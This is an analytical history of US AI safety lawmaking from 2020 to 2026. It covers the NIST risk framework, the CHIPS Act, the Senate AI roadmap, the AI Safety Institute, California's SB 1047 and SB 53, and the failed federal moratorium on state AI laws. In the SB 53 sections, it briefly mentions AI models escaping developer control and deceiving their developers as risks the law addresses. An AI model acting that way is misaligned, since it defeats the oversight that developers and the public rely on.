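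## US research and semiconductor laws, 2020–2024

The defence bill for fiscal 2021 was the first large US law with a substantial passage on AI safety. It included the whole National AI Initiative Act, which required the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to write a framework for managing AI risks. NIST is a Commerce Department agency that develops measurements and technical standards. It does not regulate companies, which can usually ignore its guidance unless another law makes it compulsory.

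### A risk framework inside the defence bill

The clause, now part of the U.S. Code, gave NIST two years from January 1, 2021 to work with companies and other agencies on a "voluntary risk management framework" for trustworthy AI. The framework had to define terms such as safety, robustness and bias, and set out ways to assess AI systems and reduce their risks. Congress barred NIST from using the framework to require any particular product or service. The same section allowed NIST to work on auditing methods and safety benchmarks, and authorised $64 million for NIST's AI work in fiscal 2021, rising to $93.7 million in fiscal 2025.

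The Act began in March 2020 as a separate House bill, *To establish the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative, and for other purposes*, with cosponsors from both parties. It became law as part of the defence bill, which Congress passed over President Trump's veto on January 1, 2021, according to *Federal AI Efforts Will Be Greatly Boosted by 2021 NDAA*, a note from the law firm Wiley. Trump objected to the defence bill for reasons unconnected with AI, mainly the legal protection of social media companies and the renaming of military bases. Two-thirds of each chamber therefore voted for an AI risk framework that many members had probably never discussed.

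The same defence bill first authorised federal incentives for chip factories, in sections that the Future of Life Institute lists. The framework clause was therefore in the same bill as industrial measures, and that bill advanced for military reasons. This is only a mild case of a measure relying on a larger bill, because the House bill was about nine months old and had hardly had time to stall.

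NIST published the framework on January 26, 2023, less than four weeks late. beSpacific's *NIST Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* reproduces a passage in which NIST cites the 2020 Act as its instruction and describes the framework as voluntary and open to any sector. The framework divides the work of handling AI risks into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. A company that uses AI to screen job applicants might list the ways the system could go wrong, choose a test for each, and make someone responsible for acting on the results. No federal rule requires a company to do any of this. In March 2026, Representative Ted Lieu was still proposing to make federal agencies use the framework, through the *Federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Act of 2026*.

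Voluntary standards can gain legal force later. The NIST framework originated in a little-noticed clause of a defence bill, and Colorado legislators later wrote it into a binding law. As enacted in 2024, the state's AI law offered companies a legal defence if they followed the framework and fixed the violations they found.

### The AI provisions of the CHIPS and Science Act

Congress passed the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 because of semiconductors. A chip shortage had stopped production at car factories in 2021, Taiwan made most of the world's advanced chips, and members of both parties wanted to stay ahead of China. Congress had authorised incentives in the 2021 defence bill but had not funded them, so chip makers and their customers lobbied for the money. *Senate AI Blueprint Proposes ‘Emergency’ R&D Surge* (Ambrose, 2024) describes Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer, a Democrat, as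 a key architect of the Act. His main Republican partner was Todd Young of Indiana. Universities and scientific societies wanted the Act's second half, which promised large funding increases for research agencies. The Senate passed the Act by 64 votes to 33, with 17 Republicans in favour, and the House by 243 to 187.

Inside Higher Ed reported that the Act provided more than $50 billion for semiconductor research, development and manufacturing, including $39 billion in incentives for factories. All of the Act's AI safety text is in its science division, the *Research and Development, Competition, and Innovation Act* (2022). FindLaw reproduces the division's research ethics clause, which is in the last row below.

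| Provision | What the law says | Who has a duty |
|---|---|---|
| AI standards (section 10232) | Support standards and guidelines for safe and trustworthy AI, and create a risk framework | NIST |
| AI testbeds (section 10232) | NIST may set up facilities to study how AI systems fail or how attackers exploit them | Nobody |
| Biometric testing (section 10226) | Offer makers of facial recognition and similar products tests of accuracy and bias, and publish the findings | NIST |
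| Biometric standards (section 10227) | Write performance standards for high-risk identification systems | NIST |
| Research ethics (section 10343) | Make funding applicants address ethical and societal considerations where these apply | The National Science Foundation (NSF), and through it the applicants |

The order to create a risk framework added very little, because NIST was already writing one and published it five months later. The biometric programme was newer and had an industrial element, since Congress told NIST to prioritise products from companies headquartered in the United States.

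The research ethics clause came closest to a binding rule, because a researcher who ignores it can lose a grant. The law gave the NSF, which funds much of the country's university research, until August 2024 to change its instructions to applicants. That year the NSF was still asking the public how to carry out the clause. The NSF interpreted the clause as covering safety and security as well as ethics. The clause places no duty on a company that trains models with its own money.

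Much of the NIST text began as a separate House bill in 2021, which the House science committee approved before leaders added it to the larger package. The text put no burden on chip companies, so they had no reason to oppose it, and there is no sign that any member's vote depended on it. Without the CHIPS Act, Congress might well have put these clauses in another research or defence bill within a year or two.

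### Authorised and appropriated money

When Congress authorises a sum, it permits an agency to receive that much. The agency gets the money only when Congress appropriates it, usually in a yearly spending bill. The Act both authorised and appropriated the chip money, but the research agencies had to wait for later budgets. A NIST spokesperson explained this distinction to FedScoop when asked about the agency's funding.

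In fiscal 2023, the first budget after the Act, the NSF, NIST and the Energy Department's science office together received $19.6 billion of the $22.4 billion authorised, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *CHIPS and Science Funding Update*. The gap between authorised and actual funding then widened. The Congressional Research Service's *The National Science Foundation (NSF)* (2026) gives the NSF's authorised sums, and the engineering society ASME's *Congress Finalizes Most FY 2026 Appropriations* gives the final figure for 2026.

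| Recipient | Authorised | Appropriated | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip research and manufacturing, in the Act itself | More than $50bn | More than $50bn | All |
| NSF, fiscal 2024 | $15.6bn | $9.1bn | 58% |
| NSF, fiscal 2025 | $16.7bn | $9.1bn | 54% |
| NSF, fiscal 2026 | $17.8bn | $8.75bn | 49% |

The NSF did slightly worse in 2025 than the table suggests, because President Trump cancelled $234 million that Congress had labelled as emergency funding.

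The 2020 Act authorised about $391 million over five years for NIST's AI work, less than one percent of the chip funding. After those authorisations ran out, Congress told NIST to spend at least $55 million on AI research and measurement in fiscal 2026, according to Federal Budget IQ. That minimum is well below the $93.7 million authorised for fiscal 2025.

A safety measure can therefore become law as part of a larger bill and later lose out when legislators divide up the budget. In fiscal 2024, members of Congress earmarked so much of NIST's budget for local projects that its core laboratories lost nearly $100 million, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *CHIPS and Science Funding Gaps Continues to Stifle Scientific Competitiveness*. The AI policy lead at Monument Advocacy, a lobbying firm, told Axios (2024) that the funding level threatened NIST's role in AI safety. Neither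 source gives the amount lost to AI work specifically, and the competing demand came from ordinary local spending rather than an industrial-policy coalition.

### The Senate forums and the $32 billion roadmap

In 2023, after ChatGPT had made AI a public issue, Schumer formed the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group with Young, the Republican Mike Rounds and the Democrat Martin Heinrich. They arranged three briefings for senators that summer and held nine "AI Insight Forums" with more than 150 outside experts that autumn. One forum dealt with safeguarding against AI risks, and others covered innovation, jobs, elections, privacy and liability, and national security.

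Fifteen of the 31 people listed for the first forum worked for technology companies, including the heads of Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI. Leaders of unions and civil rights groups attended too. *The Road to Regulating AI* (Frazier, 2024) reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren questioned whether the process was open enough.

The four senators published their roadmap on May 15, 2024, advising committees on what to legislate. Its best-known request was for at least $32 billion a year in federal spending on AI innovation outside defence. The figure came from the National Security Commission on AI, which in 2021 had estimated such research spending at about $1 billion and recommended doubling it every year for five years. Spending had reached only about $3 billion in fiscal 2023, according to Ambrose, and Congress had capped the next two budgets. The senators therefore wanted emergency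 appropriations, the route Schumer had used for chips. Rounds justified the sum by saying that China was spending about ten times as much on AI development as the United States (quoted in *US Senators Unveil AI Policy Roadmap, Seek Government Funding Boost*, Insurance Journal, 2024).

The spending passages are specific. The senators listed CHIPS Act accounts that still lacked money and endorsed bills by number, including the CREATE AI Act, which would give researchers shared access to computing power. The chapter on safeguarding against risks fills about a page and a half and contains no bill number, sum of money or deadline. In it, the senators encouraged companies to test their systems and not to release ones that fell short of industry standards. They asked committees to work out what circumstances would justify requiring a test before release, but did not propose such a requirement. They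 also asked committees to consider whether the law needed new liability standards.

The roadmap is specific about safety in its budget requests but vague about safety obligations for companies. The senators sought money for NIST's testing facilities and the US AI Safety Institute, for model-evaluation tools at the agency responsible for nuclear weapons, and for work on AI-assisted chemical and biological threats.

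Technology companies mostly welcomed the document. Civil society groups were "almost uniformly negative", according to Tech Policy Press. Maya Wiley of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, who had attended the forums, complained in Roll Call's *Senate AI ‘road map’ potentially a dangerous detour, critics say* (2024) that it dealt almost entirely with investment that would help large technology companies. EPIC (2024), a privacy group, joined 52 other organisations and advocates in a rival report, *Put the Public in the Driver’s Seat*. They objected to committing a huge amount of public money without explaining how it would serve the public. They wanted an industrial policy that put the public interest first and kept the technology industry from becoming more concentrated.

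Roll Call also pointed out that the roadmap did not mention extinction, although hundreds of researchers and executives had warned of it a year earlier. This criticism is slightly unfair, because the introduction refers to "potential doomsday scenarios" and a later passage asks committees to assess how likely artificial general intelligence is and how large its risks would be. But no specific safeguard follows from either passage.

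Schumer replied that the roadmap was balanced and meant to "supplement, not supplant" the committees, which would write the bills. He also told the *New York Times* that AI was changing too quickly to regulate easily and that the group had not wanted to rush. Fortune (2024) quoted that remark and observed that the senators showed no such hesitation about spending $32 billion a year. The difference is partly defensible, because Congress can stop funding a programme the next year, while a badly drafted regulation may stay in force for decades. But this reasoning did not rule out a modest rule with an expiry date.

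The contrast in detail is not enough to show that industrial aims displaced safety. The majority leader controlled the Senate's schedule and spent a year on a process that ended mainly in a spending request. But any AI bill would have struggled in an election year with control of Congress divided. Rumman Chowdhury, a US science envoy who had briefed the group, thought it unlikely that the senators could have advanced specific legislation. No earlier draft with a mandatory testing clause is publicly known.

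The industrial half of the plan also failed, so it cannot have used up votes that safety rules needed. Congress never approved the emergency money, and neither the CREATE AI Act nor the other AI research bills the senators endorsed became law before that Congress ended in January 2025. The research computing project survived on a small scale, and in 2025 the House and Senate spending committees backed $25 million and $30 million respectively for its pilot. Chip export controls, which the senators had also raised, were later disputed in defence bills. The main recommendation to become law in its own right was a binding rule on intimate images.

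### The AI Safety Institute and its successors

The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023, two days after the president's executive order on AI. It placed the institute inside NIST, with a mandate to develop tests and voluntary guidelines. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the institute examine new models before and after release. The institute had no power to demand access from a company that refused.

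Committees in both chambers approved bills to establish the institute by law. In the Senate version, the *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024*, the heading of the first title describes the standards, metrics and evaluation tools as "voluntary". After the November election, Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, told Roll Call that Congress might hold the bills over to the next session because Republicans were concerned that the institute's remit was too broad (*Schumer's AI road map might take GOP detour*, 2024). Congress did not pass the bills.

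President Trump rescinded Biden's order on January 20, 2025. In June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He told it to focus on national security risks and also to protect American companies from burdensome foreign regulation. Congress later set aside up to $10 million for the Center in the fiscal 2026 budget but did not define its duties in permanent law. In June 2026, a House committee approved a bill that would define them.

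By November 2026 the body had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) added that the center had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research.

These changes were easy because no statute established the institute. A commerce secretary could rename it and alter its purpose without asking Congress, and no law required it to publish results or protected its staff from White House direction. NIST's duty to maintain the risk framework survived the same change of president because only Congress can repeal it. But acting without a statute let the administration set up the institute far faster than Congress would have. Even with a statute, a president could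 leave the director's post empty and Congress could withhold the money, as it has from the NSF.

### Whether binding rules could have passed alone

Apart from the research ethics clause, the AI safety provisions in the 2020 and 2022 laws consisted of research and voluntary standards. This pattern fits Krutz's finding about prominent proposals and omnibus bills, but it does not show that the packages kept binding rules from becoming law, since those rules may have had too little support to pass in any form.

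The record of separate bills mostly suggests that support was weak. Members of Congress proposed many bills, and *Governance at a Crossroads* (Carvão, Ancheva and colleagues, 2025) analysed 150 AI-related ones from the Congress of 2023 and 2024 alone. In September 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, proposed a licensing system for developers of advanced models, but it never reached a committee vote. The Senate Rules Committee approved three bills on deceptive AI in elections on the day the roadmap came out, and none became law. Congress passed no separate bill establishing even the voluntary testing institute in law, although the institute had no power over companies. A requirement that all frontier developers submit to testing was therefore very unlikely to pass in those years.

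The rule on intimate images is the main exception. The roadmap had supported considering legislation against sharing such images without consent, including AI-generated ones. In December 2024 congressional leaders put such a measure, the Take It Down Act, into a large government funding bill. They removed it when Republicans cut the bill down after attacks from Trump and Elon Musk. The Act passed on its own in 2025, by 409 votes to 2 in the House. It makes publishing the images a crime and requires online platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. Teenage victims and Melania Trump had campaigned for it. Mandatory testing of frontier models had no comparable campaign in 2024, and it would have directly burdened the companies that Congress was trying to help.

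## California's two frontier AI bills and the public computing cluster

While Congress was asking NIST for voluntary standards, California state senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, tried to legally require AI developers to take safety precautions. He wrote two bills on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, and the legislature passed both. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the first, SB 1047, in September 2024 and signed the second, SB 53, on September 29, 2025.

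Both bills also contained CalCompute, a plan for a large public cluster of linked computers that university researchers and start-ups could use to study and build AI. Universities own far fewer AI chips than the leading companies. The Senate Judiciary Committee's staff analysis, *SB 53* (2025), cites a *Washington Post* report that Meta aimed to buy 350,000 AI chips while Stanford's language-processing group had 68.

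Both bills included CalCompute, had the same author and went to the same governor, so CalCompute alone cannot explain why SB 53 became law and SB 1047 did not. It could still have helped SB 53, for example by keeping the bill under consideration until its safety duties were ready.

### What changed between the bills

SB 1047 would have set rules for what developers must do to prevent disasters, while SB 53 mainly requires them to publish what they have decided to do. Most of the comparison below comes from *SB 53* (2025), an analysis that staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote just before the final votes.

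| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (law) |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Training with 10²⁶ computing operations at a cost above $100 million | Training with more than 10²⁶ operations, and heavier duties for developers with revenue above $500 million a year |
| Testing | Assess before release whether a model could cause or enable critical harm | Large developers publish how they assess catastrophic risk and summarise the results for each new model |
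| Unsafe models | Ban on release if the risk was unreasonable | No ban |
| Shutdown | Ability to shut the whole system down | No duty |
| Audits | Independent auditor | No duty, but large developers disclose how far they used outside evaluators |
| Liability | State attorney general could seek damages | No new liability for harm |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, 30% for repeat offences | $1 million per violation |
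| Transparency | Redacted safety records open to the public | Published safety framework, and a report on each model |
| Incident reporting | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life |
| Whistleblowers | Protection for employees who reported violations | Protection for employees who work on safety risks, but not for contractors |
| Updating the rules | New state board with power to change the scope | Yearly advice from the state technology department |
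| CalCompute | Body to plan it | Body to plan it |

If a model trained with $300 million of computing later contributed to a disaster, SB 1047 would have allowed a first penalty of up to $30 million, plus damages. Under SB 53, the disaster itself carries no penalty, although victims could still sue under older laws. The state can fine the developer only for failing to publish a required document, report the incident or follow its own framework, or for making misleading statements. A $1 million fine would be 0.2 percent of the yearly revenue of the smallest company subject to the full set of duties.

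SB 53 counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve an AI model doing one of a few things, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control.

### When the safety duties entered SB 53

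Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025 with provisions for CalCompute and whistleblower protection. For its first six months, the bill did not require developers to publish safety plans or report incidents. Bloomberg Law's *AI Whistleblower Measure Approved by California Senate Panel* (2025) called it a slimmed-down version of the vetoed bill. The Senate Judiciary Committee received no opposition in time for its April hearing.

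| Text of SB 53 | What it contained | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| March 27 | CalCompute and whistleblower protection | Senate, 37–0 |
| July 8 | Added published safety protocols, transparency reports and incident reporting | – |
| Committee amendments, July 16 | Added yearly outside audits from 2030, disclosure of whether a developer could shut its model down, and a $100 million revenue threshold | Assembly privacy committee, 10–0 |
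| September 2 | Revenue threshold now $500 million; operators of computing clusters had to collect information on customers | – |
| September 5 | No audits and no duty on cluster operators; maximum penalty cut from $10 million to $1 million | Assembly, 59–7; Senate, 29–8 |

The Senate Judiciary Committee analysed the March text. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysed the July text and set out the amendments of July 16. Its September analysis reports the committee's 10–0 vote and the last round of cuts. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) describes the text of September 2, including the short-lived duty on cluster operators. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025) reports the Senate's 37–0 vote, and PolicyRisk's *California SB 53* (2025) reports the final votes.

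Wiener added the main safety duties to a bill that had already cleared the Senate. He did so three weeks after a group of experts, whom Newsom had appointed following the veto, published its report on June 17. By then, California's deadlines for introducing a bill and getting it through its first chamber had passed, so a new bill would have needed an exemption or had to wait until 2026.

But CalCompute was only half of the early SB 53. The other half, the whistleblower clauses, had also met no recorded opposition, and the bill could probably have reached the Assembly with those clauses alone. They were themselves a safety measure, so the bill was not purely industrial even before more safety text was added.

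The votes do not suggest that the safety duties needed help from the cluster's supporters. The final version received eight more Senate votes than the 21 it needed, even though eight senators opposed it and none had opposed the March text. The legislature had also passed the much stricter SB 1047 a year earlier, so the governor's signature was harder to get than the legislature's approval.

The September cuts look like an effort to get it. The Assembly committee's staff wrote that the amendments since July were meant to "address opposition concerns". After the signing, Wiener thanked Newsom for "working with us to refine the legislation", according to the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025). In these statements, neither the staff nor Wiener said who asked for which cut.

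Some of the smaller changes matter as much as the loss of audits. The July text would have required developers to report any theft of a model's weights, the numerical files that make it work. The final text requires a report only if the theft causes death or injury. If foreign hackers copied a frontier model and nobody was hurt, the developer would have no duty under this clause to tell the state. Another change made the bill stricter by lowering the threshold for a catastrophe from more than 100 deaths or serious injuries to more than 50.

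### What the cluster brought politically

While the bill was on Newsom's desk, Senator Scott Wiener's office said in a press release, *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, that CalCompute "advances an industrial policy for AI". Economic Security California Action, a group that campaigns on economic inequality and corporate power, co-sponsored both bills. In California, a sponsor is an outside organisation that promotes a bill and often helps to draft it. In *Governor Newsom Signs SB 53, Establishing California as Global Leader* (2025), the group's parent organisation, Economic Security Project, presents CalCompute as a public alternative in a market that Amazon, Google and Microsoft dominate.

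This makes CalCompute unlike most industrial policy for AI, which mainly helps the companies that a safety rule would burden. The cluster would serve academics and small firms, which have hardly any duties under SB 53. If California ever builds it, its users will have little reason to fight rules for large developers, and some may want those rules. That would resemble the feedback Meckling described in climate policy, where subsidies create a constituency for regulation.

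It is harder to show that the cluster brought SB 53 any supporters in 2025. In April, when CalCompute was half of the bill, the Senate Judiciary Committee listed 16 supporters, mostly AI safety and privacy groups. By September the supporters included the University of California, which might host the cluster, as well as the California Federation of Labor Unions, the Iron Workers and the service workers' union SEIU California. None of these was on the April list. An industrial measure would be expected to attract such allies, and the bill reserved three of the 14 seats on CalCompute's planning body for labour representatives. But the unions and the university may have joined because of the cluster, the safety duties or the bill's growing prominence.

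Wiener's press release also quotes the heads of two AI start-ups, Elicit and Scorecard. Both praised the information the bill would make public, and neither mentioned computing power.

The main argument for SB 53 was about risk. Secure AI Project, which co-sponsored the bill with Economic Security California Action and the youth-led group Encode, wrote with its allies that developers themselves warned of serious dangers and were managing them without any duty to inform the public. SB 1047's supporters had used a similar argument for stricter rules. They included Encode, the Center for AI Safety's political arm, the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and Elon Musk.

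SB 1047 had much more powerful opponents. OpenAI argued that the federal government should set such rules and that the bill might drive engineers out of California. Meta feared that the bill would discourage developers from releasing models for anyone to download and modify. According to KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*, the bill became the top target of Silicon Valley lobbyists and also worried prominent politicians such as Nancy Pelosi.

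The opponents of SB 53 were mostly trade associations. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed it outright. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association said they would oppose it unless Wiener changed it further. Their joint letter raised four main complaints:

- The bill singled out developers by revenue, although a small company could also build a dangerous model.
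- Reports to the state could expose trade secrets or security weaknesses.
- AI did not need its own whistleblower law.
- A fine of $1 million was too high for what might be a paperwork error, and companies should have at least 60 days to correct mistakes.

None of these complaints concerned CalCompute. The cluster seems to have done the bill no harm and to have given it the same advantages that SB 1047 had: a co-sponsor, some goodwill and a better answer to the charge that Wiener only wanted to restrain AI.

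### A cluster without money

SB 53's cluster provision is easy to support because it does not yet cost anything. It creates a temporary body to plan a cluster but does not fund building one, and even the planning provision takes effect only after the legislature appropriates money. The state agency responsible estimated that the planning would cost $2.5 million.

The consortium's report is due on January 1, 2027. The UC CalCompute Coalition's *Primary Documents*, an undated page from an advocacy group, states that the legislature has appropriated no money, and its companion page, *What the Consortium Does*, states that nobody has been appointed. Both pages may predate the state budget of summer 2026. An outside group has asked for private donations on the funding site Manifund to write the report itself (Manifund's *CalCompute framework report research funding*).

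Meanwhile, California's public universities and colleges have started to look elsewhere for computing power. KQED's *Why California’s Universities Are Setting Up Their Own AI Data Centers* (2026) reported in late November that the University of California was considering its own data centres but had made no formal proposal. The community colleges were asking the state for $21 million for a separate AI network.

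The safety duties, by contrast, took effect in January 2026 without waiting for an appropriation. The order was the opposite in the CHIPS and Science Act, where the industrial half got its money first. The order in California also suggests that no essential member of the SB 53 coalition made its support conditional on the cluster, because such a member would presumably have insisted on funding for it.

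### Why Newsom signed the second bill

Newsom's stated reasons for the veto do not explain very well why he rejected SB 1047 but signed SB 53. He objected that SB 1047 covered only the largest and most expensive models, regardless of whether they were used in risky settings, and might give the public a false sense of security. SB 53 also covers only the largest models, regardless of where they are used. He wanted rules that could adapt, but SB 1047 would have let a state board update its scope, while SB 53 only provides for yearly advice to the legislature.

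The veto message's concern that strict rules might curtail innovation fits an industrial-policy explanation better. The announcement of SB 53 promoted California as home to 32 of the world's top 50 AI companies. Under the definition used here, sparing a favoured industry from regulation is industrial policy, and it probably influenced both decisions far more than the cluster did.

The weaker duties are therefore the most convincing explanation, and experience in other states supports it. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of state and international rules, found that the strictest frontier AI bills had failed while modest ones that mirrored industry practice had become law. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, also requires safety frameworks and incident reports. It did not include a computing cluster because New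 York was already building one under a separate programme. A law much like SB 53 could evidently pass without CalCompute, but the two cases are not fully independent because Hochul acted after California had set an example.

It is less clear that the duties had to be as weak as they became. CSIS notes that Illinois later approved a frontier bill that mandates outside evaluation, a requirement California had dropped. But Illinois acted in 2026, when new models had made politicians more concerned about AI risk, and its bill did not need Newsom's signature.

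The working group probably helped too. Its leaders were Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, who had publicly criticised SB 1047. Their *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* endorsed no particular bill but recommended transparency, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and outside evaluation. Newsom had asked for evidence before regulation, and a second veto would have been awkward now that people he had chosen had provided it.

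However, the report cannot explain the law's exact terms. Legislators removed the audits even though the group had stressed independent evaluation. They also kept a revenue threshold, although the group had called such thresholds "generally undesirable" in the report. The trade associations quoted that passage against the bill. Legislators seem to have followed the experts where large companies could accept the advice and departed from them on audits, which many companies could not accept.

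The companies changed their positions mostly because SB 53 imposed weaker duties. Anthropic had given SB 1047 cautious support and became the first major developer to endorse SB 53, but only on September 8, three days after the last round of cuts. In its letter, Anthropic praised the bill for relying on disclosure instead of the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the year before. Meta had opposed SB 1047 and called SB 53 "a positive step", in a statement that KQED reported after Newsom had signed. These endorsements made it politically easier for Newsom to sign SB 53, but the companies had not changed their minds about SB 1047.

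Conditions outside California also changed. Newsom said the law was particularly important because the federal government had failed to act, and Congress had just dropped a proposal to block state AI laws. With only two bills to compare and several changes between them, nobody can say precisely how much each change mattered.

### How much SB 53 adds to what companies already did

Critics say that SB 53 mostly turns existing company practice into law, and its supporters hardly dispute this. Wiener's office said that the bill "codifies these voluntary commitments", and Anthropic told legislators that it and many of its competitors already followed these practices. The co-sponsors gave this as a reason to pass the bill, since the burden would be small.

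The law's supporters reply that companies can abandon voluntary practices. Anthropic argued that companies building more powerful models would face growing pressure to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to compete, and that a common legal duty would relieve that pressure. The law also requires some things that companies had not generally been doing. Large developers must send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally, which may include models the public has never seen. Developers must also report cases in which a model deceives them, outside a test designed to provoke deception, in a way that materially raises the risk of a catastrophe. Wiener's office called this reporting requirement a world first.

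The reply works well for incident reports and whistleblowers, where the law gives the state information it had no right to before. It is weaker for the safety frameworks. A developer must follow its framework, but it writes the framework itself and can later relax it, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Competitive pressure could therefore still lower the standard.

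Enforcement also depends on somebody noticing a breach. The law omits the auditors who would have checked compliance from 2030. The September amendments also removed whistleblower protection for contractors, including the outside specialists companies hire to test their models. The attorney general will therefore have to rely mainly on the companies' own documents and on employees willing to come forward.

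## The attempt to block state AI laws through broadband funding

While Scott Wiener was working to pass SB 53 in the California legislature, Republicans in Congress were trying to stop states from enforcing laws like it. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year freeze on state AI laws as part of President Trump's tax and spending bill, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, then rewrote the freeze as a condition on federal broadband grants, and on July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. AI was a very small part of the bill, which Republicans wanted for its tax cuts and hoped to pass by July 4.

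### How the freeze got into the budget bill

Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade*, a newsletter article from June 2025, traces the idea of blocking state AI laws to a May 2024 blog post by the policy analyst Adam Thierer. The post, published by the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, suggested a "learning period moratorium". In December 2024 a bipartisan House task force floated preemption together with a strong federal standard. When the White House invited comments on its AI Action Plan in early 2025, OpenAI, Meta, Google and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz asked it to override state laws in some form. OpenAI and Google wanted a national framework in their place, though OpenAI's would have been voluntary. The task force's Republican co-chair, Jay Obernolte, told a conference in February that "we can't preempt something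 with nothing", and so seemed to agree that states should get something in return.

By May, Obernolte was defending a provision that did exactly that. As DLA Piper quotes it, the House text would have barred states from enforcing "any law or regulation limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems for ten years. It contained no federal rules to replace the state ones. The House Energy and Commerce Committee approved it 29 to 24, according to IAPP's *Proposed federal moratorium on US state-level AI regulation passes House committee*. Before the floor vote, the drafters exempted state laws that impose criminal penalties, and the House passed the whole bill 215 to 214 on May 22 (IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state-level AI regulation heads to US Senate*).

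The clause had received little public discussion. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia voted for the bill in May, then announced in June that she would oppose it if the Senate sent it back with the freeze still in it. Krutz found the same inattention in large packages, and here it helped the side that wanted fewer rules.

### Reconciliation and the Byrd rule

Republicans held 53 Senate seats, seven short of the 60 needed to end debate on an ordinary bill. So they were using budget reconciliation, which limits debate and lets certain budget bills pass by simple majority. Any party with a narrow majority is tempted to add its other priorities to such a bill. The Senate adopted the Byrd rule in the mid-1980s to keep unrelated provisions out, after Senator Robert Byrd counted 122 of them in one reconciliation bill.

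The Congressional Research Service's *The Senate's Byrd Rule* (2025) lists six tests for unrelated material, two of which threatened the freeze. Under the rule, which has no House equivalent, a provision fails if it changes neither federal spending nor revenue, or if its budget effect is "merely incidental" to its other purposes. When a senator objects, the presiding officer rules on the advice of the parliamentarian, the Senate's nonpartisan expert on procedure. If the objection succeeds, the provision is removed and the rest of the bill proceeds, unless sixty senators vote to keep the provision.

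A plain ban on enforcing state AI laws costs the federal government nothing, so it should fail. Obernolte had argued in committee that the freeze would "safeguard" $500 million that the bill gave the Commerce Department to modernise federal computer systems with AI (Inside Global Tech, 2025). The link to that spending was weak, since the department could buy software regardless of what Colorado or California required of private companies.

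The Byrd rule allows provisions that change the "terms and conditions" of spending, which past parliamentarians have taken to mean terms that are necessary to decide how the money is distributed. Rules about who qualifies for a benefit usually pass, so Cruz, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, made the freeze on state AI laws a rule about who qualified for a grant. His text of June 5, which Axios' *Senate Commerce reconciliation ties AI ban to broadband funds* (2025) describes, added $500 million to the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment programme (BEAD), which pays for internet connections in places that lack them. States that regulated AI could not receive any of the added money.

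Even some Republicans expected the provision to fail, but the Senate parliamentarian, Elizabeth MacDonough, cleared it on June 21. Inside Global Tech's *Senate Parliamentarian Clears Revised State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Reconciliation Bill* (2025) called the decision a surprise. Days later, MacDonough reopened the question and asked Cruz for another rewrite, according to Senator Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, in The Hill's *Senate parliamentarian requests AI moratorium be rewritten in 'big, beautiful bill'*. MacDonough then cleared the new version too.

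### The $500 million and the $42 billion

BEAD already had $42.45 billion, all of which the Commerce Department had promised to the states. The new money would have made the programme about 1.2 percent larger. Senators spent the last week of June arguing about whether the freeze applied to the new money or to the existing $42.45 billion.

Cruz maintained that the moratorium applied only to the new $500 million, so a state that took none of it would have no new obligations. His office told Broadband Breakfast that the Congressional Budget Office had confirmed this reading (*Cruz Revises AI Moratorium, Claims it Doesn't Target BEAD Funding*, 2025). Cantwell disagreed in *Impacts of Section 0012 AI Moratorium Provisions on BEAD Funding*. The Commerce Department had committed the existing BEAD money to the states, but the states had not yet committed it to the companies that would build the networks.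 She read the bill as preventing a state from committing that money until it certified that it would not enforce its AI laws.

In *The AI Moratorium*, Bullock and Arnold (2025), two lawyers at the Institute for Law & AI, took a middle position. They agreed with Cruz that the conditions themselves covered only states that accepted new money. But a separate clause let the department withdraw "grant funds" from any state that broke the conditions, without limiting which funds or when the state had received them. A state could take a little of the new money, misjudge what the freeze covered, and lose its entire broadband grant.

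Cantwell used the example of Utah, which had $317 million in BEAD money and a law requiring businesses to disclose when customers are dealing with generative AI.

| Reading of the late June text | If Utah refused the new money | If Utah took it and still enforced its AI law |
|---|---|---|
| Cruz | It would keep its grant and its law | It would put only its share of the $500 million at risk |
| Bullock and Arnold | It would keep both, unless the department withdrew the grant for another reason and reissued it with the new conditions | It could lose the whole $317 million as well |
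| Cantwell | It could not pay network builders until it agreed to the freeze | It could lose the whole $317 million as well |

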